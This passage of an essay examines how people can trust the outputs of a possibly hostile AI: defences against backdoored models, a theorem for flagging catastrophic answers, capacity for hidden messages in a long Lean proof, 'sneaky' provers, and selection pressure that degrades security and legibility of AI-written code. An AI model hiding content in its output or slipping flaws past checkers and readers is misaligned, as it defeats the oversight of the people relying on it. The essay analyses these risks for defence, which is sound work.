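A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. For example, suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule on the numbers modulo n, so that f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for every u. An untrusted model P is right on 85% of inputs, and an attacker chose the 15% where it is wrong. To find f(x), the buyer picks u at random and computes P(x + u) − P(u). Each query is a uniformly random input, so each answer is wrong with probability 15%, and the difference is wrong at most 30% of the time. If the buyer repeats this 101 times and takes the most common answer, the result is wrong less than once in 3,000 cases. Corrupting P at x doesn't help the attacker, because the buyer doesn't need to query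 x itself.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, develop this into defences with proofs that the buyer ends up with essentially the same model whether or not the supplied one had a backdoor. The defences assume nothing about the supplier, but the proofs hold only if the task's correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a similarly structured function. The paper also proves that no defence of this kind can work for every task. It is unknown whether approving loans has such a structure, let alone writing text.

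### A theorem about safe distillation

An online essay, *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, proves that people can sometimes use a possibly hostile AI to build a model and still catch a catastrophic answer. Let g be the behaviour people want, which they can observe by asking trusted humans but can't write down. The AI supplies a model f meant to copy g. A wrong answer would be catastrophic on one input x*, which is picked at random and unknown to the people. After testing, they deploy f with a procedure that flags suspicious inputs. The procedure must flag x* if f(x*) differs from g(x*), and flag only a small share of inputs if the AI was honest and f is a faithful copy.

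The people don't need to find the flaw by inspecting f. They ask for g's answers on many random inputs and consider the set C of all candidate functions, from some limited class, that agree with those answers. If the class has 2^k members, the chance that C contains any function that differs from g on more than 1% of inputs, after m samples, is at most

2^k × 0.99^m.

For k = 1,000 and m = 71,000, this is far below one in a million, so nearly all members of C agree with g on a typical input. To decide whether to trust f(x), the people count how many members of C give the same answer as f, and flag x unless more than half do.

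C is far too large to list, so the AI has to do the counting and prove its result. Protocols known since the 1980s let a powerful prover convince a weak verifier that a set is large, but not when the set is much too small. With the numbers above, a faithful copy triggers a flag on at most about 2% of inputs. If the AI can't pass off a quarter of C as more than half, a wrong answer at x* has at most about a 4% chance of going unflagged. More samples lower both figures.

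The theorem greatly reduces the need to trust the AI, but its assumptions are demanding. The AI has to take part in every decision after deployment. It must also do a count involving 2^1,000 candidates even in this tiny example, which no physical computer could do directly. The number of samples grows in proportion to k, so a class of functions that take a trillion bits to describe would require about 70 trillion trusted answers. The hope in the essay is that acting acceptably has a fairly simple description even if human values do not, which would keep k small. This is a guess, and the usefulness of the approach depends on it.

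The most important assumption is that x* is random. In the loan example, the attacker picks the application, and could pick one of the few inputs where many members of C are wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the results on undetectable backdoors. It is more relevant to a disaster an ordinary user might run into by accident. The essay lists triggers chosen by the AI as an unsolved problem.

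### The three questions side by side

The table assumes that the checker works and that people wrote the specification.

| Kind of output | Can people discard it after the check? | What does a typical specification cover? | What does it act on? | What can cover more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes, if they only need the theorem | The truth of the theorem, but not the wording, names or order of steps | The checker, then readers and anyone who reuses its parts | Deleting the proof, isolating the checker |
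| Program | No, they want to run it | Returned values, but often not time, memory, network use or leaks | Computers, data and connected systems | Frame conditions, noninterference, sandboxes, proved limits on actions |
| Physical design | The file, but not the object they built from it | Behaviour within the modelled physics, but not unknown effects, by-products or later uses | People and the environment | Better models, prototypes, gradual introduction |
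| Trained model | No, they want to use its answers | Average accuracy on test cases, but not rare or specially chosen inputs | Decisions, users and other models trained on its output | Random numbers from the buyer, removal without detection, flagging with proofs |

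## Verified proofs and programs that nobody understands

The genie in Christiano's 2010 story proves the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the help of Claude, the company's model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper to explain them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. The day after the announcement, the Lean community declared full confidence in the proof.

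There is no sign that the proof contains anything like the genie's threat, but nobody can read 17 million lines to make sure. Unlike a verifier, people who can follow a proof or program may notice content unrelated to the checked claim, can judge whether the method would work elsewhere, and can repair the proof or program when something changes.

### Proofs too long to survey

Mathematicians faced this problem long before AI could write proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of these arrangements can occur in such a map, which nobody could repeat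 by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem changes what counts as a proof. Traditional proofs are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through the whole argument and check it. Part of Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable, so belief in the theorem rests partly on the experiment of running a computer. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a brilliant colleague called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought appeals to a computer have the same logical form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable than that Simon is.

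Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check that something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, a better way of checking can replace surveying, which is roughly what happened with the four-colour theorem. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a version in 2005 that Coq checked in full. Few people doubt the theorem now, though nobody can survey its proof.

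In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a proof of about 200 terabytes. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. This is possible only up to n = 7,824. Their solver split the problem into about a million cases, and a separate program checked its record of the deductions, so nobody has to trust the solver. The record contains no explanation of why the colouring first fails at 7,825, and there may be none much shorter than a long search.

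### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann proof does contain ideas that people can learn. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained its basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. (In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 cannot lie between 1 and 999.)

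The checking was unusually careful. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. So neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the specification. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

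The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not reach them. This did not protect the dozens of people who compiled the source to reproduce the export, because Lean files can run code while they compile.

The proof's length was partly a joke. Alpöge first claimed that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said three days later that he found big numbers hilarious and had made the Lean code as long as he could. He bet that most of it was unnecessary. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages.

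None of the checks depended on length, so the joke left a lot of room for other content. If every line offered a free choice between two equivalent wordings, 17 million lines could carry 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, which on the same assumption could carry about 9.5 kilobytes, or a few pages of text.

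### The manuscripts of October 2026

Six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from one unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted only 127 problems with such a proof, about 34% of the 372. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That check was much easier for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it.

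People had to check results without a Lean proof by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because of a sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two borrowed. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Papers in the rest of the collection depend on one another in similar ways. For example, Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page solution relies on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed.

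Readers' reports varied. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton estimated that checking and digesting the proofs he cared about would take months, and found the quality of the writing very uneven. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". But Hector Pasten thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

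Another reader, Roman Sauer, recognised his own method, a trick he had often used that replaces a geometric space with an object from a different field. He told Proofs and Prompts that this trick and two papers based on it appear in the solutions of two problems that "could not be farther apart". He learned something useful about how widely the method applies, which he could not have learned from a verdict of "accepted".

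Readers had also noticed a problem in one of ten earlier results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August. The result improves a bound on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of many dimensions. Scientific American reports that its proof depends on an argument that the model presented as its own, but that came from a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator. A proof checker could not have caught this, because the theorem can be true whether or not the paper credits Miller. Finding the omission took someone who understood the argument well enough to recognise it.

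### Algorithms checked before anyone could explain them

Some algorithms are so simple to check that understanding them seems unnecessary. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, reduces this to 49. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In 2025, the same company's AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for complex numbers.

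Each of these algorithms is a table of coefficients. Number the entries of the two input matrices and of the result from 1 to 16. The algorithm forms R products, each multiplying a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and then adds up the products with further weights. Call the three sets of weights u, v and w. The algorithm is correct if

Σ u(i,r) v(j,r) w(k,r) = t(i,j,k) for all i, j and k,

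where the sum runs over the R products. The number t(i,j,k) is 1 if entry k of the true result contains entry i of the first matrix times entry j of the second, and 0 otherwise. That gives 16³ = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. They don't explain why 47 or 48 products are enough.

People can build on such an algorithm without an explanation. AlphaTensor had also found a way to multiply 5 × 5 matrices with 96 multiplications in the same simplified arithmetic. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced this to 95 by applying transformations that preserve correctness.

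The equations also don't cover rounding error, which a user of the algorithm may care about. A real computer rounds the result of every step, and two algorithms that are correct in exact arithmetic can accumulate very different errors. Engineers who understand the structure of an algorithm can often predict where it will lose accuracy. Without that understanding, they have to add an accuracy requirement to the specification or test for accuracy.

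OpenAI's October release also contains algorithmic results, including faster methods for multiplying large matrices and large whole numbers. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a summary that calls neither practical yet. As long as nobody runs these algorithms, only the claim that they exist has any effect, so their rounding errors or other unchecked properties can't hurt anyone.

### Using a theorem without understanding its proof

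Alpöge's result can be used in a well-known test for whether a number n is prime. The test does a short calculation with n and a smaller number called a base. A prime passes for every base, while a composite number fails for most. In practice, people try a few random bases and accept a tiny risk of error. But the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's code also proves, implies that every composite n fails for some base no larger than 2(ln n)². For a 300-digit number, trying about 954,000 bases is therefore enough. Once the checkers have accepted the code, anyone who relies on this bound could delete all 17 million lines of it.

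The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* similarly describes the Lean check as the closest thing to confirmation that anyone can offer for now. A proof that is both unreadable and unchecked is worth very little. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman say they have an existence proof for a theory of particle physics, but the mathematical physics post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) calls the proof's form useless because it consists of tens of thousands of unchecked pages.

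Many mathematicians object that they want more from a proof than a true statement. In September 2026, 28 winners of the Fields Medal warned in an open letter that AI companies' approach to open problems could close lines of inquiry without producing understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues signed it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could find new uses for them, some of them practical. Aaronson notes that the alternative is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models.

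Root.cz reports that in November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof's method to further functions. No human had yet reviewed the whole proof. The extension assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that their formal versions match the published ones.

The more important claim for trust is that understanding provides a second safeguard, because a checker and a reader tend to fail in different ways. If a bad output has a 1% chance of getting past the checker and a 10% chance of getting past the reader, and these failures are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past both. A reader might have caught the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that two checkers accepted, because steps that exploit a bug look out of place in an argument about whole numbers.

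With theorems, however, people can often add a second safeguard by running more proof checkers. The Lean community did this for the Riemann hypothesis with many checkers, including the two with soundness proofs. That probably protects better against a false theorem than a tired reader does.

Extra checkers help much less with programs, because they would all leave the same properties unchecked. But a reader might ask why the leaking sorter opens a network connection. The calculation above is still too optimistic if the generator is hostile, since it could pick a program that gets past both the checker and the reader. The winners of the Underhanded C Contest wrote harmful code that seemed simple and readable, so feeling that you understand a program is not strong evidence that it is harmless.

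People who understand an AI's output also have to go back to the AI less often. Suppose a hospital uses a verified program to calculate drug doses, and the rules for one drug change. If the hospital's engineers understand the program, they can edit the relevant part and verify it again. If they don't, they have to ask the AI for a new version, and the AI gets to choose again, this time among the programs that would pass verification under the new rules.

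### Shorter versions and different authors

People can let untrusted systems simplify a proof without risking a false result, because a checker can test the new version against the same theorem. A checker can also test a simplified program against the original specification, although properties that the specification doesn't cover may change.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring how hard a proof is to understand by its size, counting only what the proof adds to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A program could shrink a proof by replacing passages with references to the library, or by introducing a new definition for a recurring pattern. Letovsky accepts that there may be other criteria, and the new versions of the Riemann proof suggest that there are. The version that Sernau's team wrote for readability has about 300,000 lines, four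 times as many as the compact one.

A volunteer project first tried to delete every part of the original that the final theorems didn't use. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the result never compiled. Deleting code by a fixed rule adds no new influence, but the generator still wrote everything that remains.

Sernau's team reduced the code by more than 99%. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify across the old file boundaries, and packed the result into new definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all of the code and documentation under human direction. The new version has much less text in which to hide something and may be easier to follow, but it comes from the same family of models as the first. Whatever might have led Claude to put something in the first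 version could have led it to do the same in the second. ITHome adds that no mathematician had read the new version in full.

Giving the job to another company's model would avoid this particular problem. ITHome quotes an online commenter who claims to have covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines using only OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. A different model is less likely to share the first one's aims, and its new wording and ordering would destroy many hidden messages by accident. However, a close paraphrase keeps the original lemmas and the structure of the argument. The second model also makes its own choices, so its influence replaces some of the first model's.

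Showing the second model only a short outline of the first proof limits what the first generator can pass on. If the outline has 3,000 characters of plain text, at 8 bits each, it can carry at most 24,000 bits from the first proof into the new one, whoever wrote the outline. This assumes that the second model has not seen the original proof elsewhere, such as in its training data. With so little information, the second model may be unable to rebuild a difficult proof.

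Readable intermediate lemmas divide the problem into smaller parts. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) splits the argument into 14 components and links 107 statements to the Lean source. One component is an estimate showing that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a bound over very long ranges of numbers. Lean has separately checked that a bound of this kind implies the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician can therefore study that implication without reading how Claude proved the estimate, and could later replace the proof of either with a better one.

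How much influence this removes depends on who writes the lemmas. If the generator writes them, it decides which ideas people see and which names and definitions they will reuse. If people write the statements, the generator can fill the gaps between them. People can then check the result and delete the generated parts unread, so that they read only what they wrote themselves. But they have to know enough to choose useful steps, which is hardest when the generator's main idea is new to them.

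People can also write the whole explanation. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, nine researchers checked the argument in a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the result had inspired further work by August. OpenAI later took the same approach with a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that some problems have no fast solution. The company asked outside experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to write their own explanations of the result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

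Human authors who start from the ideas and choose their own words remove much more of the generator's influence than editors who polish its text. But they work slowly, and many use AI. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein wrote an incomplete 265-page account of the Riemann proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and Root.cz notes that no independent person has fully reviewed them. Lean does not check such accounts, which can be easier to read than the code and still leave out what matters.

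## How unchecked properties drift without an adversary

Alpöge made the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis longer on purpose, but AI output can also become harder to read without anyone intending it. Programs can become less secure and harder to change in the same way. This happens through selection, as developers keep the outputs that do best on the property they check and train models to produce more like them. Any other property that tends to be worse in those outputs then gets worse over time.

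### The best of 1,000 candidates

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 programs for a task and people keep the one that scores highest on some measure, such as speed. If the scores are normally distributed, the best program will score, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

Each program also has a quality that nobody scores, such as how easy it is to read. Call the score s and the quality u, scale both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. Then

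u = r·s + √(1 − r²)·e,

where e is random variation unrelated to s. Selecting for s leaves the average of e at zero, so the winner's average quality is r × 3.24. If r = −0.3, that is −0.97, almost a full standard deviation below the average candidate.

With a correlation of −0.3, the score accounts for only 9% of the variation in readability, and someone who looked at a few dozen programs might not notice any connection. Yet the winner is less readable than the average candidate about 84% of the time. Suppose a program does damage when its readability is more than two standard deviations below average. Then about 2.3% of all candidates would do damage, compared with 14% of winners.

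If the correlation r is positive, selection improves the unchecked quality. A positive r is plausible in many cases, since a good programmer tends to write code that is both fast and clear. A negative r is more likely when two properties compete. For example, lines that guard against an attack take time to run and add another way for the program to fail a test. The sign of r has to be determined by experiment.

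Adding candidates to a single round of selection has diminishing effects. With a million candidates instead of 1,000, the winner's score rises only to 4.86 and its quality falls to −1.46. But if developers train the model until the winner is typical of its output and then draw another 1,000 candidates, the quality falls by another 0.97, as long as the spread and the correlation stay the same.

### Pass or fail instead of a ranking

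A verifier only accepts or rejects outputs, and it shifts their other properties more when fewer of them pass. Suppose a program in the same model passes if its score exceeds a threshold. If half of the candidates pass, their average score is 0.80 and their average quality is −0.24. If only one in 1,000 passes, average quality falls to −1.01, slightly lower than when picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates. If 99% pass, the check has almost no effect.

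Repeatedly training a model on outputs that pass can greatly change their unchecked properties, even when the check is fairly easy. Suppose a model has two ways of writing a function. The careful way handles an unusual input safely and passes the tests 50% of the time. The careless way ignores that input and passes 60% of the time, because shorter code leaves less room for mistakes. After each round, developers train the model on the outputs that passed, so that it uses each way in proportion to its share of the passes. Each round therefore multiplies the odds that the model uses the careless way by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If the model starts out careless 1% of the time, it is careless 28% of the time after 20 rounds and 94% after 40.

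The verifier never compared the two ways of doing the task, but training favored the one that passed more often. This pressure disappears once both always pass, but it returns if developers move on to harder tasks where the pass rates differ again.

### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Engineers saw selection exploit unspecified properties long before language models. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He confined the circuit to a block of 100 cells on a chip that software can rewire, and he provided no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat at most once every tenth of a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible.

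A computer generated 50 random configurations, loaded each onto the real chip, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then bred the next generation mostly from high scorers, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible faults. The score had to be gradual, since earlier attempts that recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold had failed.

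Adrian Thompson fixed the cells' outputs at constant values to find out which cells mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of these had no path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed them. He suspected that they acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the temperatures it was exposed to during the search, a range of about 10 °C, but its output became unsteady at 23.5 °C and at 43 °C. When he moved the winning design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

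The score measured only how well a circuit worked on one patch of silicon in one laboratory, so circuits that depended on those conditions could score highest. Strictly speaking, nothing had declined, because the search began with random circuits that couldn't do the task at all. Human designers usually avoid depending on such conditions by following rules that the search didn't have, such as making all parts of a circuit keep time with a shared clock.

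### Correct solutions that people can't follow

Researchers have to measure a property before and after selection to show that it declines. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, did this for legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

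Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was valid. They were reliable on solutions from the model before training, but slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

The grader in this experiment gave only a pass or fail, so the result supports the argument that repeated training restores the pressure. But the measure of legibility was narrow, since a reader with an hour might follow a long solution that someone with 45 seconds could not.

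The later paper *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning and earn rewards only for the final answer. It concludes that such rewards alone are not enough to ensure either that the reasoning influences the answer or that others can use it to verify the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the rewards make either property worse.

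### Working code with security holes

Tests of what a program does often don't cover how an attacker might misuse it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests for features in real open-source projects. A human programmer had written each feature with a security flaw that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again from a description of what it should do, with only a general reminder about security. They then ran separate tests for whether the new code worked and whether it had the old flaw.

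The agent that produced working code most often, SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, did so for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. So 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. One of them checked passwords in Django, a web framework. When an account has no usable password, Django's secure version runs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual, but the agent's version returned immediately. An attacker who times the responses could learn which usernames exist.

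More recent models do better. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks. Through May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Cursor editor had the highest security score on it. Of its solutions, 84.9% worked and 24.0% both worked and were secure. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 87.2% and 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so 57% of its working solutions still failed the security tests. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the gap between working and secure code.

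Compagna excludes solutions in which a model apparently recalled the published fix from its training. In *Recall, Not Reasoning* (2026), he reported that such recall had inflated some earlier scores, and that security scores remained far below functionality scores after the correction.

These figures show that functional tests miss many security flaws, but they are weak evidence of drift. Humans got every task wrong first, so a model could write insecure code simply by imitating them. Newer models have also scored higher on this benchmark. Endor Labs ran Claude Sonnet 4 in the Claude Code agent in February 2026, and about 13% of its working solutions were secure. For Fable 5.1 in the same agent, the share was 43%, though Endor Labs had since changed its scoring. If training on functional tests does harm security, something else has more than offset the harm.

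Other results from Zhao and colleagues fit the idea of drift better. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all the tested models could solve, its code was secure 21.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the older model. These are averages over three agent programs, and in one of them the newer model's code was more secure.

They also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid in each task. The share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share of working ones fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the model had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions were secure and 50.0% worked. So for this model, attention to security seems to make working code somewhat less likely. Zhao and colleagues note that some developers use test results as rewards when they train coding models. If those tests check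 only whether the code works, such training would favour the less careful behaviour, as in the example with two ways of writing a function.

### Changes that pass now and cause trouble later

Programmers also care whether they can extend a program, which functional tests don't measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which changes were human-written, and approved only 68% of them. The estimate of roughly half allows for this inconsistency.

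Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so quality doesn't always decline as test scores rise. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after feedback.

A poor change can cause failures much later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to update a scheduling program called CronTab to work under Python 3. Some names the old code used no longer existed. The project's developer had solved this with an alias that also covered code the tests didn't run. The agent fixed only the code the tests ran, and passed. Later, an agent had to make CronTab accept Sunday as the last day of a range. It succeeded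 when it started from the developer's version, but failed 8 of 10 tests when it started from the earlier agent's version, because the missing names caused errors in code unrelated to the task.

Such problems can build up when agents work on their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents repeatedly extend a program as its requirements change. It measures how much redundant code accumulates and how much complexity is concentrated in already complex functions. According to the paper, pass rates can stay stable while the code becomes harder to extend.

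### Formal code can be poor code

These maintainability studies relied on tests. Specialists in formal proof have argued that formal verification would not protect people from "slop" (bulky, careless AI output) either, because a verified program can be as badly organised as any other. Some people hope it will, because a proof is much stronger evidence than tests that a program is correct.

Requiring a proof can also create pressure toward programs that are easier to verify. Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The proof can follow the same steps, showing that each insertion keeps the sorted items in order. Merge sort repeatedly splits the list into halves, so its proof must also show that the halves are shorter than the whole, or the program might never finish. Both programs satisfy the sorting specification, but for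 a million items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million.

A generator that is rewarded for verified programs, and fails more often with merge sort than with a slower sorting algorithm, will learn to write the slower one. Current models can probably verify either easily, so this example is harmless. The same pressure may matter for programs that are hard to verify.

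A formal definition can also be correct and still make later work hard. In a proof assistant, facts about a function that processes a list from the front may be easy to prove, while the same facts about an equivalent function that works from the back are hard. Anyone who builds on the second function has to work around it or rewrite it. A similar problem arises when Lean users want a program from a proof. Lean proofs can use the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to compute them. This can make a theorem much easier to prove, but the proof may then contain no method that a computer can run. A user who wanted the method, and not only the theorem, then has to start again.

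### What the remedies leave unchecked

If people can measure the neglected property, they can prevent this drift by adding it to the check. In the model with 1,000 candidates, selecting for s + 0.3u instead of s keeps the winner's average quality at zero and lowers its score only from 3.24 to 3.09.

Adding u to the selection criteria can make other properties drift, though. Suppose a third property, v, has a correlation of −0.3 with u and none with s, so selecting for s alone leaves v unchanged. If people give s and u equal weight, both rise by 1.92 standard deviations and v falls by 0.82. The Django login is a small example of this, since the fake password check improves security by making some responses slower.

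The measurement may also capture only part of what people care about. SusVibes has an average of 3.5 security tests per task, which check for a flaw that someone has already found, so a program that passes them may have other flaws. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) adds structural checks to functional tests. In one task, an agent has to extend an addition function to more types of number. Writing a separate version for each type passes every functional test but fails the structural check, because later code would repeat the pattern. The benchmark covers nine such pressures on a growing program, and there are probably others.

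Adrian Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once. The chips would come from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages, so a circuit that depended on one chip's quirks would score badly. He acknowledged that the search still couldn't cover every combination of conditions.

For legibility, Kirchner and colleagues used a small language model as a stand-in for the human reader, training this verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "helpful" role, and for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "sneaky" role. After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from the original model. The helpful model was more accurate than the original but less accurate than the one trained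 for correctness alone, a loss of accuracy they call a "legibility tax".

When the verifier was as large as the model it judged, this method produced solutions that were accurate but again hard to read. The method also produces a model that is good at making subtle mistakes. In a pilot study, contractors got worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions as training went on, though the researchers warn that the study's design was flawed.

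Another remedy is to penalise length or complexity, which doesn't require knowing what might go wrong. It would probably have discouraged Kirchner and colleagues' model from solving each problem several times. But short code can be harder to read, as with the compact version of the Riemann proof. A length penalty would also discourage precautions such as the fake check in Django, because it would favour the shorter version that reveals usernames.

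Length and complexity are also imperfect signs of maintainability. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) took human and AI versions of the same change, both of which passed their tests, and had an agent make a further change to each. Verbosity and structural complexity did not fully explain why the further change went better on some versions than on others. The cause was often a subtler difference in how the code behaved. An agent that writes short, simple code could still have made CronTab's mistake.

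Developers can also select less. With 10 candidates instead of 1,000, the winner's average score falls from 3.24 to 1.54, and the loss of quality shrinks from 0.97 to 0.46. In this model, each unit of score comes with a loss of 0.3 units of quality however many candidates there are, so selecting less reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. Stopping training early involves a similar tradeoff. The model with two ways of writing a function writes it carelessly 28% of the time after 20 rounds, compared with 94% after 40, but it has also gained less accuracy.

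A KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, also limits selection. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty in all their experiments, and the model trained only for correctness still became hard to follow. A larger one might have preserved more of the original style. Limits like this don't remove flaws the model had before training, including any it learned from human code.

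Random audits are more useful against this kind of drift than against a hostile generator, where they give little assurance. If careless code becomes more common because it passes more often, it will show up in a random sample of accepted programs. *SlopCodeBench* hides its quality scores from the agents, so they can't adjust their code to raise those scores during the task. Developers could likewise measure some properties without ever training on them, though they would still have to decide which properties to measure.

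## Selective explanation of verified results

Most people never read the formal statement of a verified result. They read an account of what it means, why it matters and what to do next, and the verifier doesn't check that account. If the generator writes the account, it can still influence what people do after they delete the proof unread, and it can mislead them even if every sentence is true.

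### A theorem about fluids

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f and ∇·u = 0,

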